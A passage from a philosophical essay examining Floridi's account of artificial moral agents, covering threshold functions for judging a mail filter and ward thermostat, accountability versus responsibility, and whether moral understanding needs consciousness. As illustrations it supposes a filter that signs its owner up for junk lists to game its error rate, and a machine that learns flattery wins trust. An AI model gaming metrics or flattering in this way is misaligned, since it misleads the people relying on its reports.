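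To identify such actions in computer systems, Floridi and Sanders rank the system's possible states from better to worse, a ranking they call an entropy structure. An action is good if none of its possible transitions leads to a state worse than the one before, and evil if at least one does. They say that "some value judgement is required", because a program that deletes data might be a virus or might be clearing away data that nobody can reach. The word "entropy" can obscure this, since it suggests a physical quantity that anyone could measure without holding ethical opinions. Once people have settled the ranking, a mathematician can prove that an action is good or find a counterexample, but either result depends on the ranking being right.

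Their mathematical model of a mail filter shows this. It includes a predicate that is true of a message if and only if the message should pass to the user. The filter goes wrong when it blocks a message that satisfies the predicate or passes one that doesn't. All the ethical content is in the word "should", and the rest of the mathematics is straightforward set theory.

According to Floridi, the 2001 standard made a filter's action morally bad if it sorted any message wrongly, in either direction. The invented filter fails this test, as would almost any real one. He later preferred to allow a fixed percentage of errors, which he considered more realistic because a filter keeps adapting to its owner. This changes how strict the standard is and also applies it to the filter's whole record instead of its individual actions. With a tolerance of 2% over 1,000 messages, the filter becomes bad on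 its twenty-first error, even if that error is no worse than the twentieth.

Floridi and Sanders had already noticed in their 2001 paper that it is difficult to move from judging actions to judging agents. They count an agent as evil only derivatively, when most of its actions or intentions are evil. Since an agent could do indefinitely many things, they say that "most" has to refer either to a limited period and type of action or to a prediction about what the agent will do. The percentage standard takes the first option, so someone still has to choose the period and the type of action.

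### Measuring well-being on a ward

Floridi's hospital thermostat needs a more elaborate threshold function. The thermostat is a futuristic one that can revise its own operating criteria, and so counts as an agent. It is morally good if and only if it keeps the patients' actual well-being within an agreed tolerance of their desired well-being. Each of a finite number of aspects of well-being gets a number, and the threshold function f measures the distance between the actual numbers and the desired ones.

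There is more than one way to measure that distance. Suppose a ward has two patients, each with a desired well-being of 10. On Monday they score 7 and 6, and on Tuesday they score 5 and 10. The straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 on Monday and √(5² + 0²) = 5 on Tuesday, so the thermostat does equally well on both days. Adding up the shortfalls gives 7 and 5, which makes Tuesday better. Taking only the largest shortfall gives 4 and 5, which makes Monday better. To choose between these measures, someone must decide whether it is worse for two patients to be fairly uncomfortable or for one to be very uncomfortable, which is a question of fairness, not geometry. All three measures also treat a patient who scores 12 as just as far from the target as one who scores 8.

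Floridi does not say whose desires set the target. A feverish patient may want a cold room that her doctor thinks is bad for her. Adam Poulsen, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, thinks care robots should adapt to the values of individual patients, though only in situations people have specified beforehand. His proposal would give the patient some say over the standard, within limits the designer sets.

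The thermostat's score also depends on things it cannot control. If influenza spreads through the ward, the patients' well-being falls whatever the heating does, and the thermostat counts as morally bad. A fairer function would compare the patients' condition with what it would have been under the best possible heating. But that second condition would have to be estimated, and Floridi wanted evaluations to rest on what the observer can see.

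### Moral standards and technical ones

Floridi also applies the threshold to MENACE, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses. He admits that giving it a moral role takes "a little contrivance". Suppose a company sells a computer game in which a similar program is the opponent. If customers can beat the program too easily, the game may fail in the market. Floridi therefore says the program behaves unethically if and only if it loses a game after a sufficient learning period. Let T(M) be the number of games a program starting in state M needs before it never loses again, and let T₀(M) be the largest number its makers will accept. The program is ethical if T(M) ≤ T₀(M).

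This standard is awkward to apply because no finite series of games can prove that a program will never lose again. The surest test is to open the boxes and check whether any losing moves are still possible. But by Floridi's own account, MENACE is not an agent to someone who can see its beads.

A more basic problem is that a program that plays noughts and crosses badly seems a poor product rather than an unethical one. If the company were selling to six-year-olds, it might want a program that sometimes loses, and the same method would then make the unbeatable version unethical. Nothing in the function or the tolerance distinguishes a moral standard from a technical one. Floridi's comparison with chess has the same weakness. He notes that the international chess federation rates people and machines on one scale, and asks whether ethics could have a similar one. But a chess rating measures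 playing strength, so a grandmaster who bullies his opponents can keep a high rating.

The method can also be applied to things that are not agents. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* summarises the philosopher James Moor's classification of machines. Its broadest category, "ethical impact agents", covers any machine whose ethical consequences people can evaluate, including a knife. A blunt plastic airline knife belongs to a narrower category because it is designed to be hard to misuse. A knife does not meet Floridi's three conditions for being an agent, but an airline could still let f be the sharpness of the blade and t the maximum sharpness it allows on board. Whether a knife that fails this test is a moral problem or only a breach of cabin rules depends on why the airline limits sharpness.

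Floridi begins to answer this by saying that the filter's work is morally charged because people value their email, and the thermostat's because its observables include the patients' well-being. A moral standard might therefore be one that protects somebody's welfare. The 2001 definition, which requires severe and unnecessary damage, would fit this idea and probably rule out the noughts-and-crosses example. But Floridi and Sanders also allow data to have welfare. Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, objects that Floridi fails to show why the moral community should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. This dispute matters little for the mail filter, whose owner has preferences, but it determines whether a program can act badly by deleting a file nobody will ever want.

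Agreement among people cannot supply the missing moral content either. Before the American Civil War, slaveholders used hounds to track people who had escaped. These dogs met the conditions for agency as fully as a rescue dog does, and their owners could have agreed on a tolerance, such as the share of fugitives a dog could fail to find. By that standard, a reliable hound would have been morally good. Floridi would surely reject this conclusion, and he can reply that he asks for ethical judgement, which the slaveholders got badly wrong. But then the hunt was bad because of what it did to the people being hunted, whatever the slaveholders had agreed.

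### A way of recording judgements

The threshold therefore makes more sense as a way to record moral evaluations than as a theory of what makes them correct. Floridi's wording allows this reading, since he defines when an agent is "deemed to be morally good".

Such a record can help two people who disagree about the mail filter find out whether they have looked at different messages, weighed the errors differently or set different limits. Agreeing on the tolerance in advance also prevents a company from choosing a lenient one after seeing the results. The method can accommodate rival moral theories too. A consequentialist can let f add up all the harm a filter does. Someone who thinks a filter must never disclose private mail can let f count the disclosures and set t at zero, so that no amount of accurate sorting makes up for a single disclosure.

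People do not always agree, however. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, writing in the same collection of responses as Poulsen, recommend keeping humans in the loop when the ethics of a decision is in dispute. Without an agreed tolerance, Floridi's definition can't be used to settle whether an agent's conduct is good or bad, because parties who each apply their own tolerance can reach different verdicts.

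The modest reading also helps defend mindless morality against the complaint that all the morality comes from outside the agent, because the thesis does not specify where the standard comes from. Parents judge a toddler's behaviour by standards the toddler did not choose and may not understand. A defender of the thesis must still accept that the formalism cannot explain why killing a patient is evil while losing a game is only poor play, so the people who use it must already know the difference.

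### When a new case arrives

Even people who agree on a standard may not know how to apply it to conduct that nobody foresaw. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) argue from Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. To follow a rule, a person has to know what counts as following it in the case at hand. A second rule might tell her, but she would then need to know how to apply that one, and so on. Badea and Artus conclude that any rule given to a machine is open to indefinitely many interpretations, and that some of these fit the rule's wording but would be disapproved of by the machine's makers. In an example they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, a machine told to make people happy paralyses their faces into a smile.

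Badea and Artus find the same problem in sport. American football teams once used a tactic called the flying wedge, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited it, and nobody could have deduced from the rules that a team would invent it. It was effective but dangerous, and it made the game dull, so the authorities banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or creativity, and Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued such things until the wedge threatened them.

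The invented mail filter has similar gaps. Suppose its owner's former husband sends her threatening messages. She does not want to read them, but she may need them as evidence. A tolerance of 5% does not determine whether blocking such a message is an error. Or suppose the filter can send mail and learns to sign its owner up for mailing lists whose messages it always recognises as junk. If it correctly blocks 1,000 of these messages, its error rate falls from 30 in 1,000 to 30 in 2,000, or 1.5%. It now counts as good even at a tolerance of 2%, although its owner is no better off.

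More rules would not solve the problem. Floridi suggests that 15 of the 16 guidelines in the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of ethics would make sense for artificial agents, all except the duty to improve public understanding. One of the 15 is to avoid harm, but Badea and Artus point out that prohibiting harm doesn't settle what counts as harm, especially when new technology makes new kinds of harm possible.

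Badea and Artus first propose limiting what a machine can do. A filter that can only sort mail cannot sign anyone up for mailing lists. Under their "Law of Interpretative Exposure", the risk is proportional to the machine's causal connection to the world. Proportionality seems too precise, since they give no unit for either quantity, but their general advice to give a machine only as much causal power as its reasoning can handle is sensible. They also mention the view that a moral adviser is the most powerful kind of system that would be safe to start with.

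Badea and Artus want machines to reason explicitly about values such as honesty, and to give moral goals priority over practical ones. Because a definition of honesty would itself need interpreting, they recommend showing rather than telling. The builder gives the machine the goal of developing a certain character and repeatedly adjusts the machine in response to its behaviour. Badea and Artus favour "relational values" such as being trusted, because people can report whether they trust a machine. But people can trust a machine that doesn't deserve their trust, just as they can trust a swindler. A machine with this goal might learn that flattery works better than honesty, and so interpret the goal in a way its builder didn't intend.

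In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) also look for an alternative to fixed rules and value functions, but they start from the limited resources of any agent. An agent can consider more of the entities that might matter morally, or reason further about how they affect one another, but it cannot do both without limit. *Bounded Morality* treats ethical theories as strategies that are efficient for different kinds of problem. On this view, aligning an AI system with morality depends more on its capacity for moral reasoning, and how it uses that capacity, than on imitating human judgements. Badea and Artus, by contrast, want humans to serve as moral exemplars for the machine.

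An advocate of mindless morality can reply that both proposals concern machines that make moral judgements, whereas Floridi needs only people who can judge machines. When the filter's owner discovers the mailing lists, she can change f to exclude messages the filter requested, just as the football authorities changed their rules. She would face the same problem of interpretation if a human secretary sorted her mail. Wittgenstein was writing about human rule-followers, and he also thought that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, which people show by applying the rule correctly in practice. Badea and Artus therefore seem to go further than Wittgenstein when they say that rules must always be interpreted.

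This reply explains how people can deal with new cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a tolerance agreed in advance settles whether an agent is good. The filter was good by the standard in force while it was padding its record. Its owner would probably say it had been working badly all along and that her formula had failed to detect this. She would be judging it by her reasons for wanting a filter, which the formula captured only in part. Floridi can agree with her if he treats a threshold as a fallible estimate of good conduct, which people may have to correct after the agent has acted.

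## Can something be the source of evil without being responsible for it?

When the owner of the mail filter finds that it has been exaggerating its record, she can change its settings, replace it or complain to the company that sold it. Telling the filter off would be silly. As Floridi writes, "You do not scold your iPhone apps". Many philosophers see this as a reason to deny that the filter is a moral agent. Floridi takes their objection more seriously than the ones about goals, intentions and freedom, because he accepts its premise.

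### Only a cause?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the usual account of responsibility, on which people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. Someone who pulls a drowning person from the water may deserve praise, but a lifebelt that keeps the same person afloat does not. According to the objection, a mail filter or a rescue dog is like the lifebelt, because it may cause good or evil but isn't responsible for it.

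Floridi distinguishes two reasons why people might decline to blame an agent. Blame may be unfair because the agent lacked information or had no alternative, as when a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. Blame may also be conceptually improper, meaning that it makes no sense for something of that kind, as it makes no sense to blame a lifebelt for leaking. The objection concerns impropriety, since the critic claims that the filter isn't the sort of thing that can be blamed.

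The critic sees no use in identifying a moral agent that nobody could ever hold responsible. Floridi thinks it would miss the point to reply that the critic has confused finding out who did something with deciding what they deserve, because the critic already understands the difference. He instead attacks the assumption behind the objection, that all prescriptive talk, meaning talk about how agents ought to behave, comes down to assigning responsibility. He calls this a "juridical fallacy", presumably because it treats the whole of ethics as if it took place in court. If people morally evaluate some agents without holding them responsible, they need to know which agents those are.

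He therefore calls an agent accountable for any moral good or evil it is the source of, and morally responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Anyone responsible for an act is also accountable for it, but many accountable agents are responsible for nothing.

Floridi is right that moral talk isn't all about responsibility. People call laws unjust and famines terrible without blaming them. But a critic can accept this and still hold that a moral agent must be able to give and accept moral reasons, so she doesn't need the assumption Floridi attacks. His reply succeeds only if people morally evaluate some agents, and not just events or results, while recognising that those agents are not responsible. He offers small children, the rescue dog and Oedipus as examples.

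### Correcting a child

Floridi observes that good parents morally evaluate their children's behaviour before the children are responsible for it. For example, a father might tell his two-year-old that biting her brother was unkind. Floridi infers that the father has identified her as the source of a bad action. Floridi anticipates the objection that children are an exception because they will be responsible one day.

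The reply has some force. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) describes young children as "potentially and increasingly capable" of holding moral attitudes and of being the object of them. He thinks parents have to compromise between training a child and treating her as a responsible person, and that the compromise keeps shifting towards the second: "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." On this view, the father speaks to his daughter partly as if she were responsible, so that she will become responsible.

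But rehearsal can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the girl has an illness that will kill her before she is five. Her parents would probably relax some rules, but they would still tell her that biting is unkind, and they would be pleased when she comforted her brother. They seem to be evaluating her as she is now, since they could not be doing this only for the sake of an adult who will never exist.

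The case of children supports moral evaluation before responsibility, but Floridi needs it to support moral evaluation without any understanding. A two-year-old already understands a little. She can see that her brother is crying, and she may be sorry. A newborn responds to her surroundings, moves without prompting and learns from experience, and she sometimes scratches her mother's face. Her parents trim her nails instead of telling her that scratching is unkind. If being the source of harm were enough to invite moral evaluation, parents would have as much reason to evaluate the newborn as the two-year-old. In practice, they start at about the time the child begins to grasp what they are saying.

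### Good dogs and bad dogs

A rescue dog will never become responsible for its actions, so nobody can dismiss its rewards as preparation for being responsible later. The rewards might still be training, though, and Floridi does not rely on them. The dog is plainly a source of something good, but it is less clear whether people who say "good dog" are morally evaluating its conduct or saying that it performed well.

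One way to test whether people give a rescue dog moral credit is to vary the motive. Suppose a volunteer pulls a survivor out of a collapsed hotel, and it later turns out that he had gone in to steal jewellery. People would still be glad of the rescue, but they would think less of what he did. Now suppose a dog found the survivor because she had sausages in her bag. Nobody would think less of the dog. The handler might wonder whether it would find someone who had no food, but that is a doubt about its reliability. So people were apparently not giving the dog the kind of moral credit they gave the volunteer. Floridi can reply that this is what he claims, since for him motives matter only to responsibility. But that leaves only the facts that the dog is good at finding people and that finding people is good. The same could be said of a lifebelt, which is good at keeping people afloat. The dog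 is far more flexible than the lifebelt, so Floridi's case depends on what that flexibility adds.

The example is also easy because the dog does good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers often take blameworthiness, unlike praiseworthiness, to involve liability to sanction. Calling a dog good does it no harm, so people can use the word freely. More is at stake when a dog mauls a child. Floridi remarks that people hold some animals accountable and punish or kill them if they err. Yet an owner deciding whether to have the dog put down mostly wants to know whether it will bite again. If she could guarantee that it would never meet another child, the main reason for killing it would disappear. A similar guarantee about a man who had attacked a child would not satisfy the child's parents, who would also want him to admit what he had done.

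### What Oedipus knew

In Sophocles's play, an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother. To prevent this, he leaves the couple he believes to be his parents, but he then kills a man and marries a woman who turn out to be his real parents. Floridi calls him "a moral agent without responsibility". Oedipus is not to blame, yet he remains the only source of the evil, and Floridi says the tension between these two facts defines the tragic.

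Oedipus is the wrong kind of example by Floridi's own distinction between agents it would be unfair to blame and agents it makes no sense to blame. Blaming Oedipus would be unfair because he lacked information. The objection is about agents of the second kind, and Floridi sets unfairness aside as irrelevant when he states it. Oedipus shows that someone can be the source of an evil act without being responsible for that act. A critic can accept this and still deny that something can be a moral agent if it could never be responsible for any act.

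Strawson separates two groups of pleas in much the same way. Someone who says "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" is asking the injured party not to resent a particular injury, but isn't suggesting that the agent is less than fully responsible in general. Someone who says "He's only a child" is asking her to stop regarding the agent as someone she could resent. Unlike a mail filter, which can't make any plea, Oedipus can plead that he did not know, and he does so at length and with some anger in *Oedipus at Colonus*.

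Oedipus also understands morality as well as anyone else in the play. He runs away because he knows how terrible it would be to kill his father, and he blinds himself when he learns that he has done it. A stallion that kicked its sire to death and later mated with its dam would have done the same two things, but its story would not be a tragedy. The tension Floridi describes seems to need someone for whom it is terrible to have been the source of evil.

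### Raising the river banks

If a program such as the mail filter is accountable but not responsible, Floridi says, people can still regard it as a source of evil and re-engineer it so that it causes no more. He adds that this no more punishes the program than building higher banks to avoid a flood punishes the river. He proposes a scale of censure for artificial agents, from monitoring and modification through isolation to deletion without backup, and notes that anti-virus programs already do something similar to infected files.

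The comparison shows that Floridi isn't asking anyone to be angry with software. But he surely doesn't think a river is a moral agent, and people treat rivers the way he wants them to treat a harmful program. They trace floods to rivers, regard the floods as bad and alter the rivers to prevent them.

Floridi would have to say that the program meets his three conditions for agency and the river does not, but the river may meet them too. A river and its surroundings act on each other. To an observer who does not track the rain upstream, the river rises by itself. Over decades it cuts into its bed and drops silt, until a rainfall that was once harmless causes a flood. Its interactions have changed the rules by which it changes state. Floridi already lets the timescale of observation matter for a rock, which he would count as interactive if the observer could see long-term effects such as erosion.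 To an observer who watched for long enough, the river seems to be adaptable in his sense, and a river that drowned people would be an evil moral agent.

He would presumably exclude the river because it does not learn. When an owner marks her filter's mistakes, each correction makes a similar mistake less likely, whereas a river does not get better or worse at anything. Because the filter learns, the owner can correct it by giving it examples, testing it once before buying it is not enough, and if it goes wrong she should look into what mail it has received as well as how its makers built it. These differences are all practical, affecting which remedies will work and where to look for the fault.

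Learning by itself does not seem to make a moral difference. A population of bacteria on a hospital ward can become resistant to each antibiotic the doctors try. It responds to its surroundings, changes between treatments, and reacts differently to a drug because it has been exposed to it before. MENACE, the matchbox machine, improves in a rather similar way, by losing the beads that led to defeat. The bacteria kill patients, and the doctors have to keep changing tactics, as they might against a clever opponent. Yet nobody thinks the infection has behaved morally worse than a gas leak that kills as many people.

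Adaptability might make a moral difference if an agent adapted to moral criticism. The two-year-old may stop biting because she comes to see that it hurts, whereas the filter stops blocking Welsh mail because its owner's clicks have changed some numbers. If a machine changed its conduct because someone had pointed out that it was unfair, and applied the lesson to different kinds of cases, the river would be a poor comparison. But this machine would have something like moral understanding as well as adaptability, and Floridi's account is supposed to work without moral understanding.

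### Engaging with people and managing them

Strawson's lecture was about determinism, but much of it describes how people react to being helped or hurt. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference people show one another. Moral indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt is what offenders feel about themselves. All of these attitudes rest on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of regard.

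Strawson contrasts the reactive attitudes with the "objective attitude", which is seeing a person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train. It can include fear, pity and some kinds of love. Someone who takes it towards a man can fight him or talk to him, but cannot quarrel or reason with him. People adopt it towards those they consider too disturbed or too young for ordinary relationships. They can also adopt it towards normal adults, as a matter of policy or to rest from the strains of involvement, though Strawson thinks they cannot keep it up for long.

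Everything Floridi proposes to do about a harmful program belongs to what Strawson calls the objective attitude. According to Strawson, to the extent that people take this attitude toward someone, they do not see him as a member of the moral community. Strawson was writing about human beings, but if his point carries over to software, the moral community has to deal with Floridi's accountable machines without counting them as members.

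Strawson also gives a reason to doubt Floridi's account of blame. Floridi says that the vocabulary of responsibility serves psychological and educational needs, and that people praise and blame with "behavioural purposes" in view. Strawson discusses philosophers who similarly defend blame and punishment because these practices regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. He accepts that they often do, but thinks this defence leaves out "something vital", namely the demand for regard and the attitudes that go with it. If blame were only a tool for changing behaviour, it would differ from re-engineering only in its methods. Scolding an app would then just be ineffective, and Floridi would need another reason to call it ridiculous.

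Floridi also argues for keeping blame out of the account because holding an agent responsible treats it as the patient of someone else's act of evaluation, which changes the subject from what the agent did. This fits a prisoner hearing her sentence, but people who blame someone usually expect a reply. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter on the philosopher Gary Watson's work, argues that people who hold someone answerable must be ready to listen to her answer and must consider what she is capable of now, not only when she acted. A woman whom a friend accuses of cruelty can deny it, explain herself, apologise or insist that she was right, and in each case she is acting as a moral agent again. A company could program a mail filter to apologise whenever it lost a message, but the apology would neither accept nor dispute the owner's complaint.

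None of this refutes mindless morality. Strawson describes the attitudes people take to one another, and he doesn't claim that conduct stops being good or bad when they view it objectively. If a man kills someone during a psychotic episode, his sister may feel no resentment and still think that he did something dreadful. Floridi could say the same of a program. But it is hard to tell whether "he did something dreadful" adds anything here to "something dreadful happened because of him".

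### Pride and shame

For Himma, having moral duties means that moral standards should guide one's behaviour and that others may judge it by them. This requires the ability to choose freely and to know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, an agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant, for example that a gun is loaded and pointing at someone's head, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person. Himma adds that it is rational to praise, reward, censure or punish only beings that can feel states like pride and shame, so he thinks that only a conscious being can be accountable.

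Floridi can accept most of this, since he agrees that praising or blaming software would be absurd. The argument about pride and shame shows at most that an unconscious program cannot be responsible, which he has already conceded. Himma's further conclusion, that the program is not a moral agent, depends on his starting premise that moral agency includes accountability in the ordinary sense. Most people may well use the term that way, but Floridi openly proposes to use it differently.

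Even as an argument about responsibility, the appeal to shame is incomplete. It explains why there would be no point in expressing blame to something that cannot feel shame. But people can judge that someone deserves blame without expressing it to them. Historians, for example, blame dead tyrants, who can no longer feel shame. Himma could answer that the tyrants were capable of shame when they acted. But that capacity may matter because it shows that they could appreciate what they were doing, and it would take a separate argument to show whether something could appreciate this without being conscious.

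### What an act shows about its agent

Watson's distinction between two "faces" of responsibility offers Floridi more help. Neil Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for the act if others may fairly impose sanctions on her for it. An act can be attributable to someone who is not accountable for it. A man whose parents beat every trace of kindness out of him may hurt people because he is cruel. His acts reveal a good deal about him, but others may doubt whether they can fairly punish him for not having turned out kinder.

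Attributability is a moral appraisal of an agent, not just of an outcome, and it does not depend on whether anyone may sanction the agent. Watson wrote that moral accountability is "only part, and not necessarily the most important part" of the idea of responsibility (quoted on the philosophy blog The Fourth Heaven, 2008). Watson's point seems similar to Floridi's complaint about the juridical fallacy.

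Yet attributability requires much more than Floridi's accountability does. In another passage on the same blog, Watson describes it as appraisal of an individual "as an adopter of ends". A rescue dog's search may show that the dog is playful and persistent, but if Floridi is right that the search is a game, it reveals nothing about what human lives mean to the dog. In Sophocles, Oedipus kills an old man on the road after a scuffle, knowing that he is killing someone but not that the man is his father. The killing may reveal a violent temper, but nothing in his character explains why the victim was his father.

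Watson's idea also helps explain why "evil" is an odd word for a mail filter. When people call a man evil for what he has done, they take his acts as evidence of what he cares about. A filter's bad record is evidence only of how it is likely to sort mail in future.

### What the word "accountable" hides

Part of this dispute arises because people use the same word with different meanings. The table shows how those meanings, along with Watson's attributability, apply to Oedipus and to the filter that blocks all Welsh mail.

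| Sense | What it requires | Oedipus, for killing his father | The mail filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability (Floridi) | Being the source of an act that can cause moral good or evil | Yes | Yes |
| Attributability (Watson) | The act expresses what the agent values | Not as the killing of a father, though perhaps as the killing of a stranger | No |
| Accountability (Watson) | Others may fairly impose sanctions for the act | Not for killing his father, because he did not know | No |
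| Accountability (Himma) | Being subject to moral standards that one can understand and choose to follow | Yes, with a good excuse | No |

If Floridi replaced "accountable" with "source", Himma could agree that the filter is the source of an injustice to people who write in Welsh. Floridi already agrees that nobody can sensibly censure the filter as they would a person. Their disagreement about whether it is accountable would end, although neither would have learned anything new about the filter.

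They would still disagree about whether a moral standard can apply to something that cannot recognise it. If the filter's owner had instead employed a secretary who threw away every letter in Welsh, the secretary would have violated a standard that should have guided him. The filter falls short of the same standard, but in the way that a clock falls short when it loses ten minutes a day, and the threshold function can measure by how much. To show that the filter has done wrong, Floridi needs a case in which an agent with no grasp of morality violates a moral standard. The two-year-old and Oedipus both have some grasp of morality, and the dog, which may have none, appears only as a source of good.

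Another substantive question is whether calling an agent bad means more than that bad things come from it. Floridi can fairly say that harm from an adaptive source is likely to recur in new forms, so people who record only the harm will keep being surprised. This is a good reason to find such sources and watch them closely. But hospitals have the same reason to watch resistant bacteria, so something can be a source of evil in Floridi's sense without being responsible for it. Whether such a source can also do wrong depends on how much of a moral standard an agent must be able to grasp to violate it. The way parents treat newborns and two-year-olds suggests that an agent must grasp at least a little.

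## Does moral understanding require conscious experience?

If an agent has to grasp something of a moral standard before it can violate it, then which agents can violate the standard depends on what grasping it involves. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills described understanding why an act is wrong as a set of six abilities. Semler uses her list to argue that a robot without consciousness could understand morality.

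### A broken promise

Ruth promises to drive her friend Sam to a job interview, so Sam turns down a lift from his brother. On the morning of the interview Ruth goes swimming instead, and Sam doesn't get there. Hills calls the moral judgement p and the reason for it q. Here p is that Ruth acted wrongly, and q is that she had given her word and Sam had relied on it. Her list also requires a similar case, with its own judgement p′ and reason q′. Suppose Carl agrees to feed a neighbour's cat over the holidays, the neighbour cancels the cattery, and Carl then can't be bothered. Someone who understands why Ruth acted wrongly can:

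1. follow the explanation when Sam's brother gives it;
2. explain in her own words why Ruth acted wrongly;
3. conclude that Ruth acted wrongly, or probably did, from the fact that she broke a promise Sam was relying on;
4. draw the same kind of conclusion about Carl from what he did to his neighbour;
5. give the right reason when she hears that Ruth acted wrongly, and not, say, that the pool was crowded;
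6. give the right reason in Carl's case too.

The word "probably" allows for excuses, since Ruth might have stopped to help at a car crash.

Ben's grandmother is an excellent judge of people. She tells him that Ruth behaved badly, and he believes her. Because she is reliable and he has good reason to trust her, he arguably knows that Ruth acted wrongly. But he can't say whether the fault lay in the swimming, the missed interview or the promise. If he heard that Sam had released Ruth from her promise the night before, he would have to ask his grandmother whether this made a difference. He would have to ask her about Carl too. Even if she told him the reason in Ruth's case, he might only be able to repeat it.

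Philosophers disagree about whether Ben is doing anything wrong. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives him knowledge at best, but denies that he would do better to ignore it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperative testimony can produce understanding. If Ben's grandmother talked the case over with him and asked what he would think if Sam had let Ruth off, he might then be able to judge Carl for himself, and Hills's six abilities concern what a person can do, regardless of how she learned to do it.

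None of the six abilities is defined in terms of feeling, and Ben could acquire them all even if no friend had ever let him down. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's conception is too narrow to explain why first-personal experience matters. A woman may know at once that a joke has humiliated someone at the table without being able to explain how she knows. If she has been the butt of such jokes herself, that is probably why she noticed.

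### What a moral zombie would lack

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. Her moral zombies give to charity and protect vulnerable people, but they also insult and betray people. They don't rejoice when they save a life or feel guilty when they take one. She grants that such beings are conceivable and that they would do good and harm, as hurricanes do, but she denies that they would be moral agents, because they couldn't understand what they were doing.

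Véliz holds that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt any. She imagines a woman asking a zombie to stop treading on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never been in pain. A robot might also offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Véliz says that the stranger's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason.

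She requires an agent to have "a sense of what pleasure and pain are like", but not to have had the same experience as the person it is dealing with. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. She compares sentience, by which she means at least the capacity for pleasure and pain, to an internal laboratory where people try out an action in imagination and may flinch at the harm it would do.

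A person who flinches at a harm learns something about it and also gains a motive to avoid causing it. Véliz needs both a claim about knowledge and a claim about motivation. The first is that an agent without feelings doesn't know what pain is. The second, which comes from Hume, is that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a passion. Véliz infers that "entities that do not feel cannot value" and therefore cannot act for moral reasons. The two claims are separate, because someone could know exactly what pain is like and still not care about anyone else's, as people often say of psychopaths.

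James Moor's classification of machines includes "explicit ethical agents", which can identify ethical problems and work out solutions, and "full ethical agents", which can do this and are also conscious. Véliz claims that these are the same category, because only a sentient being could do what Moor expects of an explicit ethical agent.

According to Semler, Raffaele Rodogno thinks that nobody can use "morally wrong" correctly without knowing when certain emotions, presumably ones like guilt and indignation, are appropriate. He gives the analogy of a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people can, but she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how the colours look. Likewise, an agent without moral emotions might label Ruth's behaviour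 correctly and still not grasp why Sam minds it more than he would have minded a bus breaking down.

Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor set a still higher standard, on which moral agents understand moral life in a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense". Véliz also suspects that sentience may require a biological body, since a racing heart and goose bumps are part of what people feel. Semler thinks few people would meet Wallach and Vallor's standard. She keeps one part of it, the idea that understanding involves seeing how moral reasons and actions are connected. Hills's abilities are a way to test for this.

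### Building an agent without feelings

Semler goes through the capacities that moral agency seems to require and argues that each can exist without consciousness. She begins with intentional action, which on the standard theory is action caused in the right way by beliefs, desires and intentions. These mental states often involve no feeling. Someone who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to believe this. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel any longing for it. When someone raises her arm, it may feel heavy, but her intention to raise it doesn't feel like anything.

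These examples show that particular beliefs and desires can occur without feelings, but not that a being with no feelings at all could have beliefs and desires. A teacher is still a teacher while asleep, but someone who had never been awake couldn't be one. The person who wants the marker would be annoyed to find it dry, and on some theories her state counts as a desire because she is disposed to feel such things. Semler can reply that a popular current theory defines desire by its role in producing action, and that a state of the robot could play that role. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the theory rather than the examples.

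A moral agent also needs moral concepts, and Semler excludes toddlers because they lack them. Having a concept roughly means being able to use it appropriately, and she thinks this may be demanding. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Someone with moral concepts should be able to distinguish a moral rule from a convention, such as which fork to use for fish. She thinks concepts such as equality don't require feelings. Having their trust betrayed may enrich people's concept of a promise, but they can have the concept without that experience, just as they can know what sandpaper is without ever having touched any.

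The concept of pain is harder to separate from feeling. Semler accepts that an unconscious agent would lack the first-person concept of pain, which includes how pain feels. But she thinks people use a third-person concept when someone else is in pain. An agent with only this concept could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

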